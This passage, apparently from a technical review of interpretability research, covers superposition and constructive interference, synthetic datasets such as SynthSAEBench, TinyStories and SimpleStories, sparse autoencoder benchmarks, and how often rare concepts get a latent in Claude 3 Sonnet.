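The first term is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from the other active features. If features are independent, the interference is only noise that the ReLU and a negative offset have to remove, so the signal must supply the whole readout and ‖Wᵢ‖² has to be close to 1.

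If two words always appear together, a model can give both the weight 0.71 (one divided by the square root of two) in a single dimension. When the words are present, each word's readout gets 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from the other word through constructive interference, for the correct total of 1. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own direction of length 1.

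The same thing can happen in a larger group. Suppose the twelve months have directions evenly spaced around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6, and that in every passage, mentions of months rise and fall smoothly over the year. The readout for January then gets one sixth of its value from January and five sixths from the other months. December and February raise it, and July lowers it.

A network with m dimensions and no ReLU does best by keeping the m directions along which the data vary most, a method called principal component analysis. The squared lengths of its feature directions add up to m. If a network instead stores every feature at full length and filters out the interference, the squared lengths add up to a total close to the number of features. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are 1,000 and about 10,000. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours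 constructive interference. A tight bottleneck favours it too, because a few shared directions then recover more of the data than the same number of single words.

Real correlations are never perfect, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to suppress. Prieto and colleagues examined the balance between using correlations and suppressing interference with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis, so the network seems to have used the correlations mainly when it had too few dimensions for pairs.

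### Months, the Beatles and poorly stored words

In WikiText, January shares more passages with February and December than with August. The twelve columns of data for the months therefore form a circle under principal component analysis, even before a network is trained. In a trained network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed the same circle. A readout without a ReLU explained 98% of the months' variance (R² = 0.98), although none of their directions were at right angles.

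This score shows that the months don't need a ReLU. It is weaker evidence that interference helps them, because in a layer this wide, a linear readout can separate twelve directions at almost any angles to each other if other words add little noise.

The evidence from rarer words is more direct. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. When the researchers gave the network one of these words alone, it recovered almost nothing, but on real passages R² was above 0.5 for every one of them. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the readout of "Beatles". In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and the negative offset suppressed most of the false readings.

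Counting stored features by activating them one at a time would therefore miss "Beatles". The antipodal pair of correlated features described earlier led to an overcount, because both features appeared to be stored in the weights but the network could recover neither accurately. Clean test inputs can make the superposition density of a network trained on natural data look either too low or too high.

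The network relied on context words such as "barometric" to recover "mbar", a unit of air pressure, and could not recover it in an unusual context. Its readout is partly a guess based on the words that usually appear near "mbar". Such a readout would be unreliable for detecting a rare feature in an unexpected place.

Prieto and colleagues also sorted the words in a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold:

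| Words | Readout that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 522 most frequent | linear |
| 4,073 others | only with a non-linear step such as the ReLU |
| remaining 5,405 | apparently neither |

The network's 800 dimensions held 4,595 recoverable words, or 5.7 per dimension, if a word counts as recoverable even when half its variance is lost. More than half the vocabulary seems to have been beyond the network's capacity even at this tolerance. A linear readout recovered 522 words, which is fewer than the number of dimensions, so that count alone doesn't show that those words had to share dimensions.

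The network placed many words near related ones without accurately storing whether each was present. Badly recovered words, those with an R² below 0.3, formed clusters by topic, and with only 200 dimensions, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology already occupied separate regions. A map of features that looks meaningful is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored the rare ones.

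Longer passages contain more words at once, but fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance, and a linear readout then reproduces more of the network's output. The amount of constructive interference therefore depends partly on the choice of 20 lines as the passage length, which has no obvious equivalent in a language model.

### Circles from correlations and circles from calculation

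The circle of months resembles the circle of numbers in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. But the addition table pairs all numbers equally often, so its inputs have no correlations for the network to copy.

Prieto and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". The directions for these features form a circle only if the features occur together in a circular pattern and the network has to compress them. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. If a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle, its inputs lie on a circle because of what the two quantities mean, even without superposition.

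The researchers trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. The training pairs came from the 1,000 largest cities, and each occurred at most once, so the inputs were uncorrelated. A linear readout fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the network's internal directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed just those directions. In their addition network, keeping only the sines and cosines left 94% accuracy, and removing them left 3%.

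A language model could have both reasons for a circle of months. It needs to predict which months appear near each other, and a circle also helps it answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how far the first reason can go. They studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The relevant quantity for words i and j is approximately

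log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that they occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. If this quantity depends only on the number of months between i and j, the main directions of the embeddings are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves gives the circle, and faster ones add ripples to it. The predicted shapes also matched the internal representations of large language models.

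Word embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even without data on how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-to-month entries from a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 Wikipedia words, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in the right order (they left out May). The order can be recovered from how often each month occurs near other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

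In their theory, this happens because every seasonal word in the vocabulary strengthens the seasonal pattern, while the deletion changes only the 12 × 12 entries for the months. A correlation table for the months alone would therefore miss much of what produces the circle. The experiment also suggests how a rare word could get a sensible position from common words that occur with it, even if it never appears near the other members of its group. But the researchers made the deletion in the word-embedding model, not in the training data of a large language model.

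*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this account beyond calendars by deriving the shapes that other symmetries produce, including the circle of fifths in representations of musical chords.

### The words outside the vocabulary

Bag-of-Words Superposition restores natural correlations and keeps unequal frequencies among the 10,000 words, but it cuts off the rarest part of the tail. Hugging Face lists the training text at 547 million bytes, which is roughly 90 to 100 million words. Under an ideal Zipf distribution, the 10,000th most common word would occur around 700 times. If each occurrence falls in 20 overlapping passages and training goes through the data 20 times, even that word appears up to 280,000 times during training.

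The vocabulary therefore contains no words that appear only once. Every word appears far more often than the threshold of about ten times at which the network in Henighan and colleagues' experiments could begin to store features instead of examples. The word-statistics experiment shows how a network allocates space among fairly common and very common features, but not whether it memorises a passage that contains the only mention of a name.

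A longer word list would only partly help. Each rare word adds little to the loss, so a network with limited space would probably drop it or recover it from context. To measure memorisation, researchers would also have to train networks with and without particular passages. According to Hugging Face, the word-level version of WikiText already has a placeholder in place of every word outside a fixed vocabulary.

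### Copies that keep only the simplest statistics

Researchers can also use natural statistics without choosing a list of features, by making an artificial copy of a natural dataset that preserves some of its statistics and is otherwise as random as possible. For photographs of ships, the average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, or moment. The covariance of two pixels, which measures how they vary together, is a second-order moment. A ship's outline involves many pixels at once, so it depends largely on higher-order moments.

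In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt trained image-recognition networks on each of three copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made two of the copies and took the third from other researchers. They started the networks from the same weights and tested them on real photographs.

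| Source of the training images | What the copy keeps for each class | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions | means and covariances | about 50 |
| Generative networks | also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| A better image generator (a diffusion model) | higher-order statistics more accurately | about 2,000 |

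Means and covariances are enough to account for the network's accuracy during the first 50 steps. At that stage, the network learns as much from the Gaussian images as from photographs, even though the two look nothing alike to a person. The same order of learning appeared in several types of network and in one already trained on ImageNet, so random starting weights do not explain it.

The copies do not form an exact series, because any distribution with third-order structure also has higher-order structure. Refinetti and colleagues therefore had to use image generators whose higher-order statistics they could not set. Two networks with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes.

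Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real data and testing them on artificial data. In one test, they edited photographs so that the means and covariances of one class matched those of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the other class, where guessing would give 10%. Later in training, the networks relied less on these statistics, and their accuracy on images that kept only low-order statistics often fell below chance.

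For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that moments correspond to the frequencies of n-grams, meaning combinations of n tokens. If each token is represented by a list with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere, the average of one entry is the frequency of a token, and the average product of two entries is the frequency of a pair. They could therefore generate text with the Pile's single-token frequencies but no other structure, or text with its frequencies of adjacent pairs, and they tested Pythia models on both.

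The models' predictions of the artificial text improved until between steps 64 and 256, with this first peak coming earlier for single-token text. The predictions then got worse until about step 1,024, as the models came to rely on structure that the artificial text lacks. The larger models' predictions later improved again, beyond the first peak, apparently because these models could use the beginning of a sample to adapt to the odd text that followed. A model's early reliance on token frequencies is therefore a poor guide to what it uses after training.

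These copies keep the tail that Bag-of-Words Superposition cuts off. A rare surname appears in the single-token text as often as in the Pile, but without its connection to facts about its owner. In text made from adjacent pairs, a token that occurred only once in the source always has the same successor. Longer n-grams are rarer still, so copies based on them may reproduce stretches of the original. A low loss could then reflect memorisation as well as knowledge of general patterns. Averages over a class of photographs have the opposite weakness, since one odd photograph hardly changes the mean of thousands.

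In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer on WikiText-103 and tested it on synthetic copies of the corpus that limited how many tokens could interact. Counting long combinations of tokens directly takes too much data, so they generated the copies with networks whose depth set the limit at 3, 9 or 33 tokens. The transformer's loss was similar across the copies for about 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, the transformer stopped improving on copies with only low-order interactions but kept improving on those with higher-order ones. The researchers made the copies by changing real sentences token by token, and they say that some of the original correlations may have survived.

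Image generators also learn simple statistics before complex ones, according to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026). A language model can learn the circle of months early because the circle comes from pairwise statistics. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in fully trained models, so an arrangement learned from simple statistics can apparently remain after the model's predictions depend on more complex ones.

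The order of learning may depend less on simplicity than these experiments suggest. *Position* (2026) points out that networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be the ones that low-order statistics describe well. Copies of natural data can't separate these explanations, because they inherit the same frequencies. Researchers could separate them with a clean dataset that has one rule depending on a pair of tokens and another depending on three tokens, no two of which give any information without the third. The three-token rule would apply far more often.

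## Artificial activations with skewed, correlated and nested features

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on known features by generating the activations directly, without training a language model. Many earlier tests of this kind used fewer than ten independent features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features. These features differ in frequency, tend to occur together and form hierarchies, but each activation is still an exact sum of known directions.

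### From random numbers to an activation

An artificial activation stands for what a language model computes at one token. The generator produces it in five steps:

1. Draw a score for every feature from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are weakly correlated.
2. Switch on each feature whose score exceeds its own threshold.
3. Give each active feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5.
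4. Switch off any feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
5. Multiply the direction of each active feature by its strength, and add up the results and a small fixed offset.

The thresholds determine how often features occur. The most common feature has a target frequency of 40%, which is how often a Gaussian score exceeds 0.25. The rarest has a target frequency of 0.05%, which is how often a score exceeds 3.29. The frequencies in between follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 0.5, rescaled to fit this range. The most common feature is 800 times as frequent as the rarest, whereas under the ordinary Zipf's law for words, with an exponent of 1, the first of 16,384 items would be 16,384 times as frequent as the last.

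The correlations come from 25 random numbers that all the features share. For feature i, the score is

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ εⱼ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

where ε₁ to ε₂₅ are the shared numbers, ηᵢ is a random number for that feature alone, and δᵢ keeps the variance at 1. The weights Fᵢⱼ are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and stay fixed for the whole dataset. Two features with similar weights tend to get high scores together. With these settings, the correlation between two scores is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features outside the hierarchies each occur in 1% of activations and their scores have a correlation of 0.05, they occur together about 1.4 times as often as independent features would. In the earlier example of two correlated features in one dimension, the factor was 50. The correlations are also random, whereas those that Prieto and colleagues took from Wikipedia follow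 topics.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees of 85 features each, for a total of 10,880. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as a feature for spaniels should be active only when the feature for dogs is. Siblings can't be active together.

These rules would make the children too rare, so the generator raises their probabilities in step 2. Suppose a parent is active in 10% of activations and has four children with a target of 1% each. Each child should be active in 10% of the cases where the parent is. Because its siblings will sometimes displace it, the generator raises this to 13%, which is 10% × (1 + 3 × 0.1). If the scores are independent, each child is active in about 1.07% of activations after the random choice between siblings.

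The generator fills the trees in order of frequency, so the 5,504 features left outside them are the rarest. Natural data seem to have the opposite pattern, because a rare thing, such as an obscure village or dog breed, usually belongs to several common categories.

The 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. Their directions are random, apart from a short adjustment that pushes them away from each other. The overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so a neighbour with a strength of 5 can cause a false reading of 0.75. About 34 features are active at a time, and the resulting activation has an average length of 28. Its typical reading along an unrelated direction is therefore 28/√768, or about 1, compared with 4 to 5 for an active feature.

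### Which autoencoders recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, each on 200 million activations. A latent is a learned direction with a number for how active it is. They used fewer latents than features because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

They measured three things. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. For feature recovery, they paired each learned direction with a different true direction and averaged the overlaps, so that a perfect match scores 1. The third measure, F1, tests whether a latent is active at the right times:

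F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. If a feature occurs 100 times and its latent is active 100 times, 88 of them correctly, all three numbers are 0.88. Accuracy would be useless here because a latent that was never active would score 99.95% on the rarest feature.

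The SAEs differ in how they choose which latents to use:

| Type of SAE | How it chooses latents | Reconstruction | Feature recovery and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | The first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the activation without the rest | poor | best |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs | intermediate | intermediate |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | intermediate | intermediate |
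| Matching Pursuit | Picks the best-fitting latent, subtracts its contribution and repeats | best | poor |

The Matryoshka design encourages the SAE to put common, general features into its first latents. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest F1, at about 0.88. Letting more latents be active at once raised recall and lowered precision, and no SAE came close to an F1 of 1 at any setting.

Supervised probes, which learn from examples labelled with the true feature, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features well. The SAE score of 0.88 is only roughly comparable, since it averages over latents and the probe score averages over features. Neither score covers all the features, because a true feature with no latent of its own does not lower an SAE's F1, and the probe score leaves out the 12,288 rarer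 features.

Matching Pursuit did well at reconstruction partly because it exploited accidental overlaps between features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its feature recovery and F1 fell. After subtracting one latent, it can pick whichever direction best fits the remainder, even if the corresponding feature is absent, and good accidental fits are easier to find in a smaller space. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, the better reconstruction could have been mistaken for an improvement.

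### The lower-bound argument

SAEs rely on the assumption that features are directions and that an activation is a sum of a few of them. In this benchmark the assumption is true by construction, yet SAEs still recover the features imperfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs themselves. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test, since a method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model.

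An SAE that performs perfectly on this benchmark could still fail on a language model whose features are not single directions, such as months arranged in a circle, or are correlated in ways the generator leaves out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend checking promising designs on language models too.

The argument from failure also depends on a less certain assumption, that the artificial data is no harder to separate into features than real activations. The generator chooses feature directions at random, regardless of how the features are correlated. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training tended to put features that occur together at right angles and to let mutually exclusive ones overlap. If language models do the same, their activations could be easier to separate than random ones with equally many features per dimension. The artificial features may also overlap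 more or less than real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap is similar to what a billion features would cause in Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model, but nobody knows how many features that model has.

They acknowledge that they don't know realistic values for the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the amount of superposition. To see how much this matters, they varied the settings:

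- Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most SAEs but slightly lowered F1. This fits earlier evidence that SAEs mix correlated features in a single latent.
- Changing the number of shared random numbers from 1 to 100 had almost no effect.
- A deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and up to six levels below the root, left the ranking of the designs the same.
- When the strength of a feature varied much more from one occurrence to the next, every SAE's F1 fell. The best recovery of directions then came from the oldest design, which simply penalises the total activity of its latents.

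The evidence therefore supports a general shortfall in recovery more strongly than it supports the claim that one design is best. The best design for finding directions depends on how much feature strengths vary, which is unknown in language models.

The benchmark agrees with earlier results on language models, which supports its realism. In those earlier results, Matryoshka SAEs had done well despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit had done poorly despite good reconstruction, and supervised probes had beaten SAEs. But these results were already known when the benchmark appeared, so matching them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new ones would be.

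The language-model tests are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. One of them, spurious correlation removal, checks whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession. On the artificial activations, a perfect SAE with the true directions and feature strengths scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Another test removes latents to damage one classifier without damaging its neighbours. When it removed 100 latents or fewer, its scores varied by 14 to 39% between repeated runs on the same SAE. If the reported success of Matryoshka SAEs depended partly on these two tests, its agreement with the synthetic results would be weaker evidence.

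Chanin also repeated the audit with different feature frequencies and strengths. For spurious correlation removal, the rank correlation between the test score and true feature recovery was 0.90 when strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features occurred 1.5 times as often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are unreliable, but the difference is still a reason not to treat one set of artificial frequencies as typical of all language models.

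### The missing tail

Over 200 million training activations, the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench occurs about

200,000,000 × 0.0005 = 100,000 times

A feature would have to be about 100,000 times rarer to occur only once, as singletons do. The benchmark tests how an SAE divides its latents among features it has seen very often. It can't show whether an SAE can learn a feature from a few examples or memorises individual activations instead.

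The software accepts other frequency distributions, so researchers could add much rarer features, but a long tail needs a great many of them. With 34 active features per activation, the dataset's 200 million activations contain 6.8 billion feature occurrences. For features that occur only once to make up 1% of these, the generator would need 68 million such features. It produces about 300,000 activations per second with 16,384 features but only about 7,000 with a million, so generating 200 million activations would take about eight hours even with only a million features.

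Rare features are also difficult to test, even when researchers know exactly where they occur. For spurious correlation removal, Chanin drew 60,000 activations and required at least 100 in which both features of a pair were active. Two independent features that each occur in 4.1% of activations would be active together about 100 times on average (0.041 × 0.041 × 60,000). If each occurred in 0.1%, the average would be 0.06 times. Chanin could not build any such test from features outside the 4,096 most common, even after treating two of them as one.

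### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about much rarer concepts from a production language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper's three SAEs, trained on this model, had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, although only about 12 million of the largest SAE's latents were ever active.

The researchers had no list of true features, so they searched for concepts by name. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents at the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept.

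Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Chemical elements mentioned frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

Templeton and colleagues measured this relationship for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. They chose names with few other meanings and counted how often each one occurred in a sample similar to the SAEs' training text. In all four groups, the chance of finding a latent rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve, and larger SAEs covered rarer concepts. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

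1 / number of active latents

For the largest SAE, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion active latents, more than 80 times as many.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law is the explanation. Under that law, if an SAE covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

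SynthSAEBench is far from this regime. For 4,096 latents, the rule would put the threshold at about 1 in 4,096, or 0.00024. Even the rarest artificial feature is twice as common as that, so the rule would predict a latent for most of the 16,384 features, far more than the 4,096 available. The artificial SAEs run out of latents while the remaining features are still common, so a result about which features they omit may not apply to an SAE that omits concepts because they are extremely rare.

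The larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet also split coarse features, as Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson described. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other latents in the larger SAEs, such as those for earthquakes, had no counterpart among nearby latents in the smallest.

Information about a concept can be present even when the concept has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. In the borough example, the model could name boroughs for which the researchers found no latent, which also points to a limit of the SAE. However, most concepts were about equally frequent in the SAE's training text and the model's, so the experiment cannot show which frequency matters.

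### Newer evidence on rare concepts

If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, its training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues suggested this but did not test it directly. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how much distinct data SAEs need when trained on activations from Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model. They trained each SAE on up to 1.28 billion activations in total but varied how many of these were repeats.

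Repeats can help an SAE learn a feature that is already in its data, but they cannot add one that is absent. If a feature occurs with probability p at each token, and tokens are independent, the chance that it is absent from U distinct activations is

(1 − p)^U

A feature with a frequency of 1 in 10 million has a 14% chance of being absent from 20 million independently drawn activations. With 160 million, the chance is about 1 in 9 million. Features in real text occur in bursts, so the chance of missing a rare one altogether is higher.

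Explained variance rose quickly as the amount of distinct data increased, then levelled off. The table gives the smallest tested amount that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance:

| Latents | Distinct activations needed | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 0.720 |

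The amount of data grew in proportion to the number of latents, at about 1,250 distinct activations per latent. If the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet also applied to Llama, a concept at the threshold would occur more than 1,000 times in this data, so the SAEs would need far more than one example to learn a concept.

These measurements are averages, however, and rare concepts barely affect them. Suppose 32 equally strong features are active at each token, and the SAE loses 10,000 features that each occur once in a million tokens. Explained variance would fall by only about 0.0003, far less than the tolerance of 0.005. Koriagin and colleagues recommend the smallest dataset on the plateau, which saves a lot of storage and may be enough for common concepts. Researchers would have to check rare concepts individually, as Templeton and colleagues did, to know whether it is enough for those too.

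Such checks need a comparison with chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled concepts in images and found that match quality depended on how common the concept was. But even untrained SAEs got better matching scores as they grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger set of random latents is more likely to include one that fits a concept. The human judgements in the Claude study make accidental matches less likely, but they don't measure how often such matches occur.

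The frequency rule may also fail for properties broader than single words. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looked for latents that respond to only one language. English made up 74% of the rows in a sample of the SAE's training corpus, and German, Spanish, French and Italian made up the other 26%. The rule would predict more language-specific latents for these five languages than for the others in the study, but they had fewer. One possible reason is that the SAE represents common languages mostly through latents for particular subjects and words, but represents text in rare languages through latents for the language as a whole. The frequency of a language is also a poor measure of how often a specific concept occurs in it.

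A more direct way to find rare concepts is to make them common in the SAE's data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for particular domains, because a general one can miss concepts rare in the pretraining data. Suppose a chemical compound appears once in 100 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of chemistry papers. Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general SAE would need about 100 million active latents to have an even chance of representing it, and a specialised one about 10,000. Specialised SAEs could also help separate the two possible effects of frequency, because they change the SAE's training text but not the language model. If a specialised SAE finds a feature that a general one of the same size lacks, the model must already have represented it.

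## Story corpora with a restricted vocabulary

Artificial activations contain no language. Researchers can also simplify the data while keeping ordinary English, by having a large language model write millions of short stories on a limited range of subjects, in easy words. A small model can learn to write such stories fluently, and its internal workings are easier to analyze than those of a large model trained on the web.

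### Two million stories to order

Small language models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely produced coherent English beyond a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English is too complex for models of that size or whether web text contains too many facts and topics for them to handle. To find out, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands.

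A language model given the same request repeatedly writes very similar stories, even at settings that make its output more random. Each request therefore included a verb, a noun and an adjective, picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words, and randomly chosen features such as dialogue or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl whose roof falls on her decorations in a storm. If the list contains 500 words of each type, there are 125 million possible three-word combinations, far more than the roughly 2 million stories.

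Eldan and Li trained models with 1 million to about 80 million parameters, and GPT-4 graded their completions of about 50 story beginnings. A model with eight layers, 256 dimensions and fewer than 10 million parameters scored 7.7 out of 10 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency. The largest GPT-2 model tested, with 774 million parameters, scored 6.4 and 6.0. The test favours the small model, because it was trained only on stories like these. Still, the result shows that a model can learn basic English grammar with very few parameters if it has little else to learn.

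The models do not seem to copy whole stories. When Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories short and had the models finish them, most of the new endings differed greatly from the originals. Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the new endings appeared nowhere in the training data. Eldan and Li could not rule out that the models reuse plots and change the details.

The random words produced less variety than one would expect from the number of combinations. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) reports that "once upon a time" appears in 59% of TinyStories and "there was a little" in 28%. The paper introduces SimpleStories, a corpus of about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specifies a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric) and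 a narrative feature (inner monologue). The published lists allow about 1.8 million combinations (63 × 48 × 23 × 26). The prompt also suggests a part of speech and a first letter for the opening word, so that stories begin differently. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of them.

Models trained on SimpleStories have 1.25 to 35 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Researchers can use the story attributes as labels, but these are the attributes requested in the prompt, and the story may not match them. When GPT-4o-mini tried to identify the labels from the text of 200 stories, it got 49% of topics right, 22.5% of themes and about 15% of styles and narrative features. These figures are well above chance, and Finke and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on the quality of the labels.

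### Common words without a long tail

Frequencies in both corpora are still uneven, and those of four-word phrases roughly follow a Zipf distribution. But the procedure removes most rare words. If the 1,500 words in the TinyStories list are split evenly by part of speech, each one is required in about 4,000 stories, so none of them appears only once. The generator can add words that are not on the list, but Eldan and Li limited their models' vocabulary to the 10,000 most common tokens.

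The stories keep much of the overlap between natural features. For example, dogs bark, hungry characters look for food, and a plural subject needs a plural verb. The next word is often still ambiguous. Most factual errors disappear because the stories leave out most facts, such as dates and capital cities. Some noise remains, including duplicates and stray characters from encoding errors, which Finke and colleagues found in TinyStories.

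Story corpora with a restricted vocabulary cover words well but whole sentences poorly, as in natural text. A model can therefore learn grammar from many examples of each word, but it has few chances to memorise an arbitrary fact from a single appearance. These corpora suit research on grammar much better than research on the long tail.

### How readable the neurons are

Eldan and Li also claimed that their small models are substantially easier to interpret than large ones. They ran a model with 1 million parameters on 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, and looked at which tokens most strongly activated individual neurons. Of the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer, one responded to pronouns acting as subjects and the other to actions. A neuron in another layer responded to adjectives. A fourth, chosen because it had the highest activation of all, responded when a story introduced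 its main character. Two neurons in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on web text, had no apparent role.

Eldan and Li call this preliminary evidence, and the comparison is very weak. It covers six neurons, which they judged by eye, and the models differ in size as well as training data. They also ran both models on children's stories. If a GPT2-XL neuron responds to legal contracts or computer code, its strongest activations on such stories could look meaningless even though the neuron has a clear role.

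Finke and colleagues compared two one-layer models with 8 million parameters each, one trained on TinyStories and the other on SimpleStories. The models' design lets researchers read from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start of a story to "once", and roughly 6 to 10% of the unusually strong links involved stray characters. In the SimpleStories model, most of the top links joined pieces of a single word, such as "pumpk" and "ins". The weights therefore reflect a corpus's stock phrases and errors, but this does not establish that either model is easier to understand. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of how understandable a model is.

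A larger test casts doubt on whether simple stories are enough to produce readable neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on TinyStories. In most of them, only a fixed number of neurons per layer could be active at each token. The researchers picked 100 random neurons from a model, and GPT-4o-mini described each one from the passages that activated it most. Using only the description, GPT-4o-mini then had to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

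| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The second model predicts text about as well as the sparse one, yet descriptions of its neurons were only slightly better than guessing. The readable neurons therefore came mainly from the limit on activity, not from the simple corpus. The main comparison did not include a sparse network with random weights, although earlier work found that trained and random networks can get similar scores on such measures. Korznikov and colleagues trained all their models on TinyStories, so the experiment does not show whether the same limit would work as well on web text.

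### Small circuits and mixed neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to look for small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability when the researchers switched off all the others. Switching off only those eleven cut the probability to a fifth. In 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% mark. The median was 12 neurons. These were easy cases, because all the prompts were in the style of TinyStories and the model predicted each next word with a probability of at least 0.8.

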